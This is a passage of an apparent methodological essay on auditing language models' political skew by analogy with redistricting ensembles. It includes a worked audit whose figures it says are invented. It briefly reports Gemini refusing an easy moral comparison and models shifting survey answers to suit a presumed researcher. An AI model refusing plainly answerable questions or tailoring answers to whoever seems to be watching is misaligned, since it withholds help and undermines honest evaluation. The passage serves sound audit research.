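People can approve of an answer that is wrong. In Forum AI's results, Claude came second on neutrality, yet 41% of its answers contained at least one claim that the judge marked as false. GPT-5.5 had the fewest false claims and came third on neutrality. Claude's figure is partly due to its long answers, which averaged 17 checkable claims, and to a judge that was too quick to reject claims. Even so, the neutrality and false-claim columns clearly measure different things.

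The more serious conflict arises when a true statement lowers approval of an answer. Suppose we add an accurate figure from the city's records to the two-sided answer about rent control, and the figure embarrasses supporters of the policy. Their approval falls from 66% to 55%, while opponents' approval rises from 62% to 70%. The gap grows from 4 points to 15, so the rule favours the version without the figure. That version contains nothing false, but it omits relevant evidence because one side disliked it.

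Stray and colleagues expect the opposite pressure to be stronger. Opponents would notice that their best evidence was missing and mark the answer down, and each side would object to misleading claims by the other. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis for future work. This pressure also depends on somebody recognising the error, so neither side would object to a false belief that both share. The 20 issues they chose are disputes about values, so they provide little evidence about this problem, though even disputes about values usually involve facts.

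Hall thinks a model should present both sides when the evidence is mixed or values compete, and should state the answer plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. He cites an easy case from February 2024, when Gemini declined to say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's memes had. On a contested question, a model that states the evidence plainly will sometimes look partisan to half its readers, and its developer cannot learn from a survey whether those readers are right.

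A sensible compromise would be to discard inaccurate answers first, including those that omit important evidence, and use approval only to choose among the rest. But the fact-checking may not be reliable enough for this. When Forum AI's experts judged whether individual claims were true, their agreement score was only 0.39, well below their score for neutrality. They disagreed mostly about how strictly to apply the standard, for instance whether the evidence showed that "most" countries held a certain view.

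## What a model could be compared with in place of an ensemble of maps

Most tests of a model's politics start from the tester's own standard of neutrality. With an ensemble of maps, an analyst can check whether a plan is unusual before deciding what would be fair. To do this for a language model, a tester would need a reference set of alternatives in place of the simulated maps. There is no established way to build one for political skew, although researchers have developed many of the pieces for other purposes.

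### How the parts correspond

| Redistricting | Language model |
|---|---|
| Where voters live | The text the model learned from |
| Legal criteria, such as connected districts | Published rules for the model's behaviour |
| A plan | A way of answering across many topics and users |
| Seats won | Political skew on a stated scale |
| Ensemble | Reference set |

A model's training text is its closest equivalent to political geography. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) estimated how many documents in several large collections leaned left or right. About 5% of the documents used for initial training engaged with politics, and the collections averaged about three left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. A developer who never thought about party could therefore end up with a left-leaning model, much as Chen and Rodden's programs produced Republican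 districts in Florida. The count doesn't prove that the text causes the lean, since later training could strengthen or reverse it.

A districting plan corresponds to a system's whole way of answering, and a single district to one reply, so one reply is too little to judge a system by. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes a system's political behaviour as a set of policies about whom to answer, what to say and whether to engage at all. The experiment randomly assigned the user's politics in 7,500 conversations with six companies' systems. All six systems went along with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but on climate change and Nazism five of them kept the same position whoever was asking.

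The closest precedent for treating a model as a possible outlier comes from criminal justice. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It compared COMPAS with simple statistical models that use only a defendant's age and number of prior offences and whose prediction error was within about 1% of COMPAS's. Across all such models, the average risk score for Black defendants minus the average for white defendants ranged from −0.060 to 0.120. For COMPAS, the difference was 0.194, well outside that range.

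The comparison also showed that some of the disparity was hard to avoid. Among defendants who did not reoffend, even the model with the smallest gap scored Black defendants 0.044 higher on average. The baseline was uneven, as in Florida, and COMPAS, with a gap of 0.174, was worse than the baseline.

This was an easier problem than political skew, because Coston and colleagues could use a single number, prediction error, to decide which alternatives were good enough, and the models were small enough for a computer to search. Their method finds only the two ends of the range, while a sampled ensemble would also show how common each result is.

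### Five possible reference sets

| Reference set | What stays fixed | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts | The model and its system prompt | A result that depends on one wording | A lean that appears in every wording | Low |
| System prompts that satisfy the same rules | The trained model and the rules | An unusually slanted system prompt | A lean from training | Moderate, mostly for checking compliance |
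| Retrained versions of the model | The training text and the rules | An unusual training run or panel of raters | A lean from the text or the rules | Very high |
| Other companies' models | The questions and the scoring | A model that differs from its competitors | A lean they all share | Low |
| Answers written by people | The questions and the rules | A lean that all the models share | A lean in the rules or among the writers | High |

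Testers routinely use reworded prompts and other companies' models. Using the other three sets to judge political skew is a proposal, though parts of it have precedents.

### Reworded prompts

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argued in *State of What Art?* that models should be tested with many wordings of the same instruction. They ran thousands of paraphrased instructions for 39 tasks on 20 models, and the models' rankings often changed with the paraphrase. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by an average of 28% and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%.

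Asking every question in every wording is expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, run a small sample of the combinations and estimate the rest. In the simplest version of their method, the probability that wording i gets a correct answer to question j is

σ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

where θᵢ measures how well the wording works, βⱼ measures how hard the question is, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. On a widely used exam-style test, they could estimate the spread of scores across 100 wordings for the price of running two. A political tester could replace "correct" with "presents both sides", but would have to check that the estimates were still accurate.

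Some of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from crude scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested a small Google model on science questions with 12 prompt formats. The standard deviation of its accuracy across formats was 0.28 under a rigid scoring method and 0.005 when another model judged whether each answer was right. A more recent review, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), still treats prompt sensitivity as a well-documented problem.

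Amayuelas and colleagues attributed 88% of the variation to wording, and that share did not change when they removed the random element from the models' choice of words. However, part of the 88% may be scoring error, because their scores for single passages are noisy. The scores correlated with each human rater's judgments at only 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two human raters.

A good set of wordings should also resemble what people actually type. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) extracted 3,916 templates for writing requests from real chatbot conversations, keeping the spelling mistakes ("write me a poeem about"). They combined these with 212 political issues and three framings of each issue to make about 2.5 million prompts. This partly addresses the problem Törnberg and Schimmel found, since a hundred rewordings of a survey question would probably all seem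 to come from a researcher.

Rewording prompts is like scoring one districting plan with the votes from several elections. Every audit should include it because it shows how stable the model's score is, but it doesn't supply other models or system prompts for comparison. Reworded prompts are therefore more useful as part of the measurement than as a baseline.

### System prompts written under the same rules

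A system prompt is much more like a plan, because somebody writes it under published rules and could have written it differently. Suppose the rules require balanced information on contested questions. One compliant prompt might tell the model to set out the main positions, and another might tell it to begin with the evidence, and the answers could lean differently. A tester could collect several hundred compliant prompts, ask the same questions under each and see where the company's own prompt falls. If it produced more skew than nearly all the others, the company should explain why.

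The nearest precedent is multiverse analysis, a method from psychology that Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, according to *IPMAN* (2026). It repeats an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce, to check whether a finding depends on those choices. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) applied the idea to a program that predicts who has public health insurance. Nine design decisions, with two to five options each, gave 61,440 combinations. The paper also varied how it evaluated a finished program, for example by changing which people it included. The same program could look fair or unfair depending on these evaluation choices, so somebody could present a discriminatory program as fair without changing it.

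AI models can also generate the alternatives. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI analysts studied survey data on immigration and welfare. The researchers told some to hold a prior belief for or against the claim they were testing, and gave others no stated belief. They kept the 4,392 analyses that passed an independent review. A tester could similarly ask writers with left-wing, right-wing and no stated views to draft system prompts, then discard any draft that broke the rules.

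*IPMAN* describes a dispute over whether a multiverse analysis is about the estimates or about how the choices behind them affect the result, and reports that scholars tend to favour the second view. The dispute matters here because if 90% of the drafts leaned left, that would not mean there was a 90% chance that a fair-minded company's prompt would lean left. The figure depends on which drafts the tester happened to collect and how much weight each one gets. Analysts who use Sequential Monte Carlo for maps also have to choose weights, but they must write their choice down as a formula.

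Running the prompts would not cost much by current standards. Five hundred system prompts and 300 questions would produce 150,000 answers, about as many as the Swedish team collected from its six models. The set's main weakness is that every answer comes from the same trained model. If training had given that model a strong lean, the answers under all 500 prompts might share it, and the company's prompt would look ordinary.

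### Retrained versions of one model

Training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines the model's starting values and the order of the training text. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared versions of BERT, an early language model, that differed only by seed. A measure of gender bias averaged 0.45 across the versions, with a spread of 0.11. If the seed had made no difference, the spread would have been about 0.05.

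Versions like these would show whether the released model leans further than models trained the same way usually do. If a developer trained ten versions and released the one most favourable to its preferred party, outsiders who could test the other nine would notice. A developer could also keep the seed and change the raters. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that vague or conflicting principles leave raters and training algorithms considerable discretion in ranking answers. If two panels of raters worked from the same instructions and the resulting models leaned differently, the instructions alone could not explain either model's politics.

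Repeating a leading chatbot's training many times is too expensive for outsiders. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues carried out 45 new training runs, nine at each of five model sizes, and found some outliers. Their largest models had 410 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a leading chatbot has. It is cheaper to repeat only the later training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this with three random seeds and found that some scores for cognitive biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Averaging across the seeds usually recovered the original pattern. Those biases were not political, so political skew may vary more or less than they did.

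Large models might also vary less. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical predictions, found that the predictions of higher-capacity models conflicted less often. If the same is true of chatbots' politics, the baseline would be narrow, and a trivial difference could make a model an outlier. A tester should therefore report the size of the difference as well as the model's rank.

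Lawyers have already drawn conclusions from the fact that equally accurate models can behave differently, which researchers call model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a company can almost certainly find a model that is as accurate as its current one but less discriminatory, and should have a duty to look. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a rule for when the company may stop. After training τ models, it may stop if

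b × E[U_τ − U_(τ+1)] ≤ c

Here U is the disparity of the best model so far, E[…] is the expected improvement from training one more, b is the value of each unit of improvement, and c is the cost of another model. For a leading language model c is enormous, so a developer could justify stopping after one version unless it put a very high value on reducing skew. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) adds that the version with the smallest disparity on one set of data may not have the smallest on new data. A developer that searched for its least skewed version would have to check it on questions not used in the search.

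### Other companies' models

Comparing a model with its competitors takes few resources and is often informative. The Swedish researchers compared several models and noticed that Grok was unusually conservative. Röttger and colleagues compared eight models from 2024 and found that Alibaba's Qwen often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, while the others were clearly critical.

On most issues, though, those eight models took almost the same positions. On a scale where 0 means that two models took each position equally often and 1 means that they had no positions in common, no pair differed by more than 0.02 on average. All of them were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20 issues for which the team had voters' opinions. Every model clearly tended to oppose the death penalty, on which even Democrats were almost evenly divided. A model with the same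 opinions as the rest would seem normal when compared with them, however far all of them were from the public.

Other methods find the same kind of shared lean. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) swapped the names of 984 politicians in otherwise identical sentences and asked 16 models, from developers in four countries, to classify each sentence. The models generally treated left-wing politicians more favourably. Amayuelas and colleagues averaged the results of ten models and could partly predict how the remaining model's neutral passages would shift between languages. The correlation was 0.61, or about 0.9 after correcting for sampling noise, though some of the similarity may come from the translated prompts that all the models received.

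There are also too few companies for a convincing outlier test. Even if six models were equally likely to lean either way, one would still be furthest left, and each would have a one in six chance of being that one. The companies also follow different published rules, so a difference between two models may only reflect those rules.

### Answers written by people

A tester could build a baseline without a model by recruiting writers with a range of political views and giving them the company's published rules and the test questions. The tester would score their answers the same way as the model's. If the model's answers leaned further left than nearly all of theirs, its lean could not be a normal result of following the rules. The Duke team used the public's plans in Ohio for a similar purpose.

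Nobody appears to have published such a set for political skew. The voters' opinions that Röttger and colleagues used are about the closest thing, but an opinion is different from an answer written under a rule about balance. For example, a committed Democrat may be able to write a fair summary of the case for lower taxes.

The baseline would depend largely on who was recruited. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would suit a test of fairness between the two parties, but a sample that matched the whole public would include many people who support neither. The writers would also have to work without a chatbot, which is increasingly hard to ensure. If 25 people each answered 200 questions at half an hour per question, the work would take 2,500 hours and, at $30 an hour, cost $75,000 before scoring. A government or a large company could afford that, but most academics could not.

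Human answers are most useful when combined with another comparison set. Suppose a model's system prompt is ordinary among compliant prompts, but its answers lean far to the left of the human ones. The prompt's wording is then unlikely to be the cause, and the tester should look at the training text, the raters and the training method.

### Where the comparison fails

A computer can check whether a district is connected, but there is no agreed list of permissible answers for a model. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models OpenAI's Model Spec and asked them whether particular answers complied with it. Each pair of models agreed only about 70% of the time, and the overall agreement score was 0.42 out of 1. Very different answers to the same request could all pass. If a tester relied on one model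 as the judge, the baseline would depend on how that model interpreted the rules.

Clearer rules would help. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two methods from American law, giving models principles for interpreting unclear rules and rewriting rules that models apply inconsistently. Both showed some initial promise. A tester could also build the reference set under both a strict and a loose reading of the rules and check whether the verdict changes, as Tapp and colleagues did with the settings for maps. Redistricting law is also vague in places, but it has a core of undisputed requirements.

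Political skew also has no natural unit like seats, which decide who governs whether or not an analyst likes the measure. This matters less for an outlier test than for other tests, because moving the zero point leaves the ranking of scores unchanged, so the tester doesn't have to decide where neutral is. The choice of questions remains a problem. A model might be an outlier on immigration and ordinary on taxes, and a tester who wanted a particular verdict could weight the topics to get it. One remedy, suggested by the work of Simson and colleagues, is to publish the result under every reasonable weighting. Another is to fix the weights before anyone sees the answers.

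The comparison between geography and training text has a more serious flaw, which is that developers choose their text, while mapmakers don't decide where voters live. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found about 2.5 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the Pile, a collection used for initial training, and about six for each right-leaning one in a collection used for later training. Using a reference set that holds the text fixed would mean taking these choices as given and excusing any lean they caused, much as *Callais* excuses a legislature's partisan goals.

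A tester can address this problem by treating the choice of training text as part of the plan being tested. Researchers could train small models on different collections of text and measure how much the models' political lean changes, although the result might not carry over to large models. Comparing a model with human answers avoids the problem because those answers don't depend on the developer's text. Developers have a partial defence, since they didn't write most of the text available for training. This defence is stronger for the initial training, which needs vast amounts of text, than for the smaller collections they select or commission later.

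Finally, the model that generates the alternatives may itself have the lean being tested for. If a left-leaning model drafted all 500 system prompts, the drafts might lean left too and make a slanted prompt look normal. Zhang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used models to write test scenarios, and they divided the work among three models because different models favoured different topics. Drafts from writers with opposing instructions would also help, but the left-wing drafts might be further from the centre than the right-wing ones. A better check is to build a separate baseline from each source, including people, and see whether the company's prompt is an outlier against all of them.

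A map sampler can also fail to reflect the mapmakers' stated rules and priorities, as DeFord and colleagues warn, but an opponent can change its settings and rerun it. Nobody can yet specify how likely a language model is to draft one system prompt rather than another that follows the rules equally well.

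## A worked ensemble audit of a model's political skew

An auditor who can't calculate how likely each system prompt was can still publish how she produced her alternatives, then repeat the audit with alternatives from another source. The following example does this for an imaginary company. The company and ensemble figures are invented, but the evidence about what can go wrong comes from real studies.

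The company has published rules on how its model should answer political questions, and it wrote its system prompt under those rules. The auditor can run the trained model with any other system prompt. She wants to know whether the company's prompt produces more political skew than other prompts that follow the rules. Those prompts are easy to write, but they all run on the same trained model, so she also has to check for any lean that all the prompts share.

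### The procedure

1. Publish the rules, the issues, the scoring method and the result that will count as a fail.
2. Have a generator, which could be a language model or a group of people, draft alternative system prompts under the rules.
3. Discard drafts that break the rules, without looking at how their answers lean, and continue until 1,000 remain.
4. Ask the model the same questions under each alternative and under the company's prompt, and score the answers.
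5. Find where the company's score falls among the others.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with a different generator.

The auditor chooses 60 issues and writes five open questions on each, such as whether cities should introduce rent control. A judge model grades how fully and fairly each answer presents the left's case and the right's case, giving each a separate grade from 0 to 1. The answer's score, which can range from −1 to +1, is the right's grade minus the left's, so a negative score means the left got better treatment and 0 means equal treatment. The political skew under a given prompt is the average score over all 300 questions. The auditor will call the company's prompt an outlier if its p-value is below 0.05.

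Announcing all this first prevents her from adjusting the test until it gives the answer she wants. Chikina, Frieze and colleagues (2019) warn map analysts in *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests* that choosing a test's settings after seeing the results amounts to running many tests, which requires a correction. They suggest using a few runs to choose the settings and then discarding those runs. The auditor can likewise try out her questions on 50 drafts that she later discards.

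The compliance check in step 3 must also cover the company's own prompt. If that prompt breaks the rules, the auditor has a simpler finding and doesn't need the ensemble. Models often disagree about whether an answer complies with written rules, and they may disagree about prompts too. The auditor should therefore use several checkers and publish the discarded drafts so the company can challenge them.

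### Two ensembles, two verdicts

Under the company's prompt, the left's case gets an average grade of 0.80 and the right's gets 0.56, so the skew is −0.24. The alternatives from the first generator, ensemble A, average −0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Only two of the 1,000 are at least as far from that average as the company's prompt is, in either direction. The p-value is

p = (2 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) = 3/1001 ≈ 0.003

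The auditor adds one to each count to include the company's prompt. If that prompt had come from the same generator as the others, it would have been equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks, so it would have had a 3 in 1,001 chance of being among the three most extreme.

A p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference. The gap here is 0.12, or three standard deviations, but if the alternatives had a standard deviation of only 0.004, a trivial gap of 0.012 would be just as unusual. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore reports an effect size separately from the p-value when it tests whether a change to a model alters its answers.

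The second generator's 1,000 alternatives, ensemble B, average −0.20 with the same standard deviation. Of these, 317 are at least as far from the average as the company's prompt, so p is 318/1001, or about 0.32. The company's prompt is an outlier in ensemble A but ordinary in ensemble B, although its answers are the same.

### Splitting the skew in two

The auditor can divide the company's skew into a shared lean, which is the baseline's distance from 0, and an excess, which is the company's distance from the baseline:

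skew = (baseline − 0) + (company's score − baseline)

| | Skew | Shared lean | Excess | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | −0.24 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.003 |
| Ensemble B | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0.32 |

The shared lean can come from the training, the rules, the questions or the judge. The excess comes from how the company's prompt differs from a typical alternative. If the auditor reported only the excess, the company could cite ensemble B and call its prompt normal, while its users still received answers with a skew of −0.24. Reporting only the total would lead readers to blame the company's prompt for a lean that almost any compliant prompt would have produced.

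A company could also fail the test by removing the lean. If its prompt scored 0 when ensemble A averaged −0.12, it would be three standard deviations to the right of the baseline and count as an outlier, even though its answers treated both sides equally. Reporting the shared lean (−0.12) separately from the excess (+0.12) would show readers that the prompt had corrected the lean.

Jasny and colleagues similarly separate the effect of geography from that of gerrymandering in the US House. Their result also depends on an assumption, here about the national vote. They found almost no net advantage from gerrymandering in 2020 if the vote was tied, but a Republican advantage if Democrats won 51.5%.

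### A judge model with a slant

If a judge scores every answer too far to one side by the same amount, the error shifts the shared lean by that amount and leaves the excess unchanged.

The error can be large. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, had three judge models score a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning answer and a balanced one on a scale from −100 for the right to +100 for the left. The balanced answer averaged +15.5. A judge with the same tendency in this audit would shift every score by about −0.155. That is larger than ensemble A's whole shared lean, so the true baseline would be slightly to the right of 0. Adding judges might not reveal the problem, because the three in *PoliticsBench* gave the balanced answer almost the same score. Including balanced answers as controls would reveal it, provided people from both sides had agreed they were balanced.

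*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) deals with the problem by reporting how far scores move between conditions, which assumes that the judges' bias stays roughly constant. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) provide some support for this approach in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*. They asked four models to judge articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. DeepSeek called 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, but all four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia. The difference ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 2, depending on the judge. An auditor can therefore trust the direction of an excess more than its size.

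The approach fails if the judge's bias depends on the prompt. For example, judge models tend to favour long or confident answers, and the company's prompt might produce unusually short ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement between judges and people, the risk is highest when agreement is almost perfect. One likely reason is that an accurate judge adds little random noise, so a small systematic error is easier to mistake for a real effect.

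Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. People grade a small random sample of the answers, and the analyst uses their grades to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts it from the judge's results on all the answers. Suppose the auditor finds that the judge scored answers under the company's prompt 0.05 too far left, but answers under ensemble A's prompts only 0.01 too far left. The corrected averages are −0.19 and −0.11, so the excess shrinks from 0.12 to 0.08, or from three standard deviations to two, which is close to the auditor's 5% threshold.

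The correction is also uncertain. If the judge's error typically varies by 0.3 from answer to answer, a sample of 300 answers leaves the estimated error uncertain by about 0.02. Arawjo's software reports no results with fewer than 15 human labels.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, took some easier precautions. Its main judge came from a company whose models the study did not test, a second judge rescored everything, and another check hid the countries' names. The auditor could similarly hide from the judge which system prompt produced each answer.

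### Answers adapted to the apparent auditor

The models Törnberg and Schimmel tested seemed to adjust their survey answers to suit a presumed researcher. The audit uses the same questions with every prompt, so this adjustment would mostly shift all the scores alike and add to the shared lean. The auditor would see the baseline move when she changed who seemed to be asking.

Törnberg and Schimmel gave the asker three ordinary identities for the 30 most partisan questions: a student doing civics homework, a retiree and an "ordinary American". The student identity made almost no difference, and the other two moved the answers to the right by about 0.03 on the study's measure of distance from Democrats' views. Identifying the asker as a conservative Republican moved the answers by 0.47. The choice of ordinary identity therefore seems to matter little, but all three askers were filling in a survey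 or doing schoolwork, so the result may not apply to someone chatting about the news.

The company's prompt can also affect how much the model adapts to the asker. If the prompt tells the model to match each user's outlook and most alternative prompts don't, the model's score might rise to +0.10 for a conservative asker while ensemble A's average rises only to −0.08, which would turn a left-wing outlier into a right-wing one. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend varying the asker's identity and reporting both the default score and the shift. The auditor should also repeat the split for each asker.

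### Answers and prompts that aren't independent

An auditor who asks every question thousands of times could collect enough answers to make a negligible difference look conclusive. But repeated answers under one system prompt are evidence about that prompt only. Elbouanani and colleagues faced this problem with about two billion data points, and averaged the scores for each named entity, such as a politician, before running any tests. The audit should likewise reduce the answers under each system prompt to a single score. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models shifted further towards conservatives than towards progressives, and the main test of this finding treats each model as one unit. Although they collected thousands of responses, the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, when all six models show this difference, and a two-sided test of this kind can't produce a lower one with six models.

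The system prompts may not be independent either. If the generator wrote 20 basic drafts and reworded each one 50 times, the ensemble would contain 1,000 prompts but not much more information than 20, for the same reason that similar maps reduce an ensemble's effective sample size. Even if the company's prompt were more extreme than all 20 drafts, p would be no lower than 1/21, or about 0.048. An auditor can detect this problem by checking whether prompts reworded from the same draft have very similar scores.

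A different correction applies if she starts from the company's prompt and makes a long chain of small edits. The early prompts in the chain closely resemble the company's, so the rank of the company's prompt in the chain isn't a valid p-value. The 2016 test by Chikina and colleagues corrects for this by using the looser bound √(2ε), where ε is the fraction of the chain at least as extreme as the company's prompt. If ε were 3/1001, the bound would be 0.077 and the prompt would no longer fail.

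A 1989 test by Besag and Clifford avoids most of this loss. The analyst randomly divides a fixed number of steps between two walks from the starting point, and can then use ε itself as the p-value. Both tests require a reversible walk. Map researchers know how to build one, but nobody appears to have done so for rewriting system prompts, so independent drafts are the safer choice.

### Testing many issues at once

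The auditor will probably also want to know which issues the company's prompt slants. If she tests all 60 separately at the 5% level, she should expect three false alarms even if the prompt is completely ordinary. If the issues were independent, she would have a 95% chance of at least one.

In *Projective Averages for Summarizing Redistricting Ensembles*, McCartan (2024) uses Oregon's congressional map to demonstrate the problem. Even a typical plan is unusual somewhere, so a map of where it differs from the average plan will usually have some striking patches. McCartan shows these maps for the enacted plan and seven randomly chosen simulated plans, and invites readers to guess which one is the enacted plan. After correcting for the number of precincts tested, McCartan found no unusual areas in any of the simulated plans, while the enacted plan differed significantly across almost the whole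 state.

A common correction, which *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses for repeated tests on one model, is to sort the M p-values from smallest to largest and replace the i-th with

q₍ᵢ₎ = the smallest value of p₍ⱼ₎ × M / j, for all j from i to M

Flagging only the issues with q below 0.05 should keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged issues to about 5%. If the company's prompt is more extreme than all 1,000 alternatives on immigration but ordinary on the other 59 issues, p for immigration is 1/1001 and q is 60/1001, or 0.06, so the auditor could not flag it. She would need at least 1,200 alternatives to flag a single issue out of 60. Scores on related issues, such as immigration and policing, will probably rise and fall together, and McCartan uses a method that allows for such dependence.

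Running more tests does even more harm when the baseline is wrong. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines audits that look for special treatment of people with two identities, such as Muslim women. A common rule flags such a group if a model treats it more unusually than it treats either women or Muslims. But if the model treats both women and Muslims differently, the sum of the two effects can be enough to make Muslim women stand out. The researchers built 150 artificial datasets with no special treatment of any combination and tested 738 pairs of identities in each. The common rule wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset. Their own method, which predicts each pair's treatment by adding the separate effects and controls the error rate across all the pairs, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09.

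The auditor can avoid a similar mistake by comparing the company's score on each issue with the ensemble's average on that issue. If every prompt gets a left-leaning score on immigration, such a score doesn't distinguish the company's prompt from the others.

If the auditor wants to report the most slanted issue under the company's prompt, she also needs a fair comparison, because every prompt has a most slanted issue. She can find the most slanted issue under each alternative prompt and check whether the company's is unusually bad. *PowerBench* (2026) solves a related problem in measuring the gap between a model's highest and lowest refusal rates across eight languages. Chance alone would produce some gap, so the researchers randomly reassign the verdicts to languages and subtract the average gap that results.

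An auditor who can't correct for every source of multiple testing should say so. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) corrects its tests of individual words within each comparison, but not across its nine subject areas, its models or its measures. It therefore presents patterns across subject areas as descriptive, not statistically established.

### Rules that excuse the result

The company could get ensemble B's favourable result from the first generator by adding a rule. Suppose the rule requires answers to open with the position of leading professional bodies, and this moves the average of the compliant prompts from −0.12 to −0.20. The company's skew is still −0.24, but its excess has fallen from −0.12 to −0.04 because the other −0.08 now counts as shared lean. A state can do the same after *Callais* by adding its partisan goals to the criteria.

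To fix this, the auditor should build another ensemble without the suspect rule and report the difference as the rule's effect, as Kenny and colleagues did for some of Ohio's limits on splitting local areas. The company can then defend the rule openly, perhaps by showing that professional bodies are usually right. The auditor should also check when the company adopted the rule, because one adopted two years before the audit is less suspicious than one adopted a week after a bad result.

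Vague rules can have the same effect without any manipulation. *Complexity and Geometry of Sampling Connected Graph Partitions* (2019) notes that different interpretations of legal requirements, such as those of the Voting Rights Act, can change how common extreme results are in an ensemble of maps. If "balanced" means equal space for each side in one generator and space in proportion to the evidence in the other, their baselines will differ. For maps, tests by Tapp and colleagues show that ordinary changes of settings usually move the average by less than a seat. Nobody has published a comparable study of system prompts, so the auditor can't know whether a difference of 0.08 between generators is unusual.

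### Tuning to the test

A company that knows the exact questions can search for a prompt that passes. Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett (2024), in *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric*, ran a similar search on district maps. They set a range of acceptable values for each of four measures of gerrymandering. Their program then made a short run of random changes to a map, kept the version with the most seats for the chosen party and started again from there. For every measure, it found maps that gave one party an extreme number of seats but still had an acceptable score. One map had acceptable scores on all four. They conclude that it is folly to try to prevent gerrymandering by setting limits on a measure in advance.

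Ratliff and colleagues can fall back on counting seats, but an auditor of language models has no equally direct measure. A company could draft thousands of prompts, score them on the published questions and keep one that looks ordinary on those but slants the answers to other questions. It might do this unintentionally if its staff reran the audit after every edit and kept whatever passed.

The auditor should therefore publish the issues and explain how she writes the questions, but keep the exact wording secret until the company has committed to a prompt. She also needs to replace the questions regularly. The Forum AI team replaces roughly 500 of its test prompts every month, according to Wilde and colleagues, mainly to keep up with the news. If a company's prompt looks ordinary on old questions but is an outlier on new ones about the same issues, tuning is a likely explanation.

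A company might also run one prompt for the auditor and another for the public. *Don't Change My View* (2025) adapts a method that can check for this. The auditor asks the public service and a copy running the disclosed prompt the same questions several times. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and she compares the averages for the two sets. She then shuffles the answers between the sets many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. If the original difference is larger than that, it suggests that the public service isn't running the disclosed prompt, or perhaps is running a different model.

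### What a pass or a fail means

Passing the audit means little if the audit would have missed a slanted prompt. In *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering*, Clark, Glenn and colleagues (2025) checked whether an outlier test for maps would detect biased ones. They had a program draw North Carolina congressional maps deliberately biased on one of five measures, then ran the test from Chikina and colleagues (2019) on the same measure.

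| Measure | Share of biased maps caught |
|---|---|
| Partisan Gini (average asymmetry over all vote shares) | 98% |
| Efficiency gap (difference in wasted votes) | 76% |
| Mean-median difference | 62% |
| Safe seats | 10% |
| Partisan bias (asymmetry at one vote share) | 0.5% |

The test almost never flagged an unbiased map, so no one could have spotted the problem from its false-alarm rate. Clark and colleagues suspect that the test works badly on the last two measures because those measures can take only a few values. Passing the test on partisan bias would be almost no evidence that a mapmaker's map was unbiased.

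The auditor can run the same check by adding a known slant to some of the alternatives. With a standard deviation of 0.04 and a 5% threshold, a prompt fails if it is about 0.08 or more from the baseline. If the scores follow a bell curve, she would catch an added slant of 0.08 about half the time and one of 0.16 about 98% of the time. After a pass, she can say that, on these questions, the company's prompt is not unusual among the compliant prompts this generator drafted, and that she would probably have caught an added slant of 0.16. She cannot call the model neutral, because the shared lean could be large.

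If the prompt fails the audit, the auditor may report that it produces more skew than nearly all the alternatives, give the size of the excess and ask the company for an explanation, but she may not say that the company intended the skew. Kenny and colleagues found statistically significant partisan effects in the Michigan and Iowa maps, but they don't call either map a gerrymander because nonpartisan bodies drew them. Similarly, a company might include an instruction about legal risk that changes the model's answers on abortion without intending to change them.

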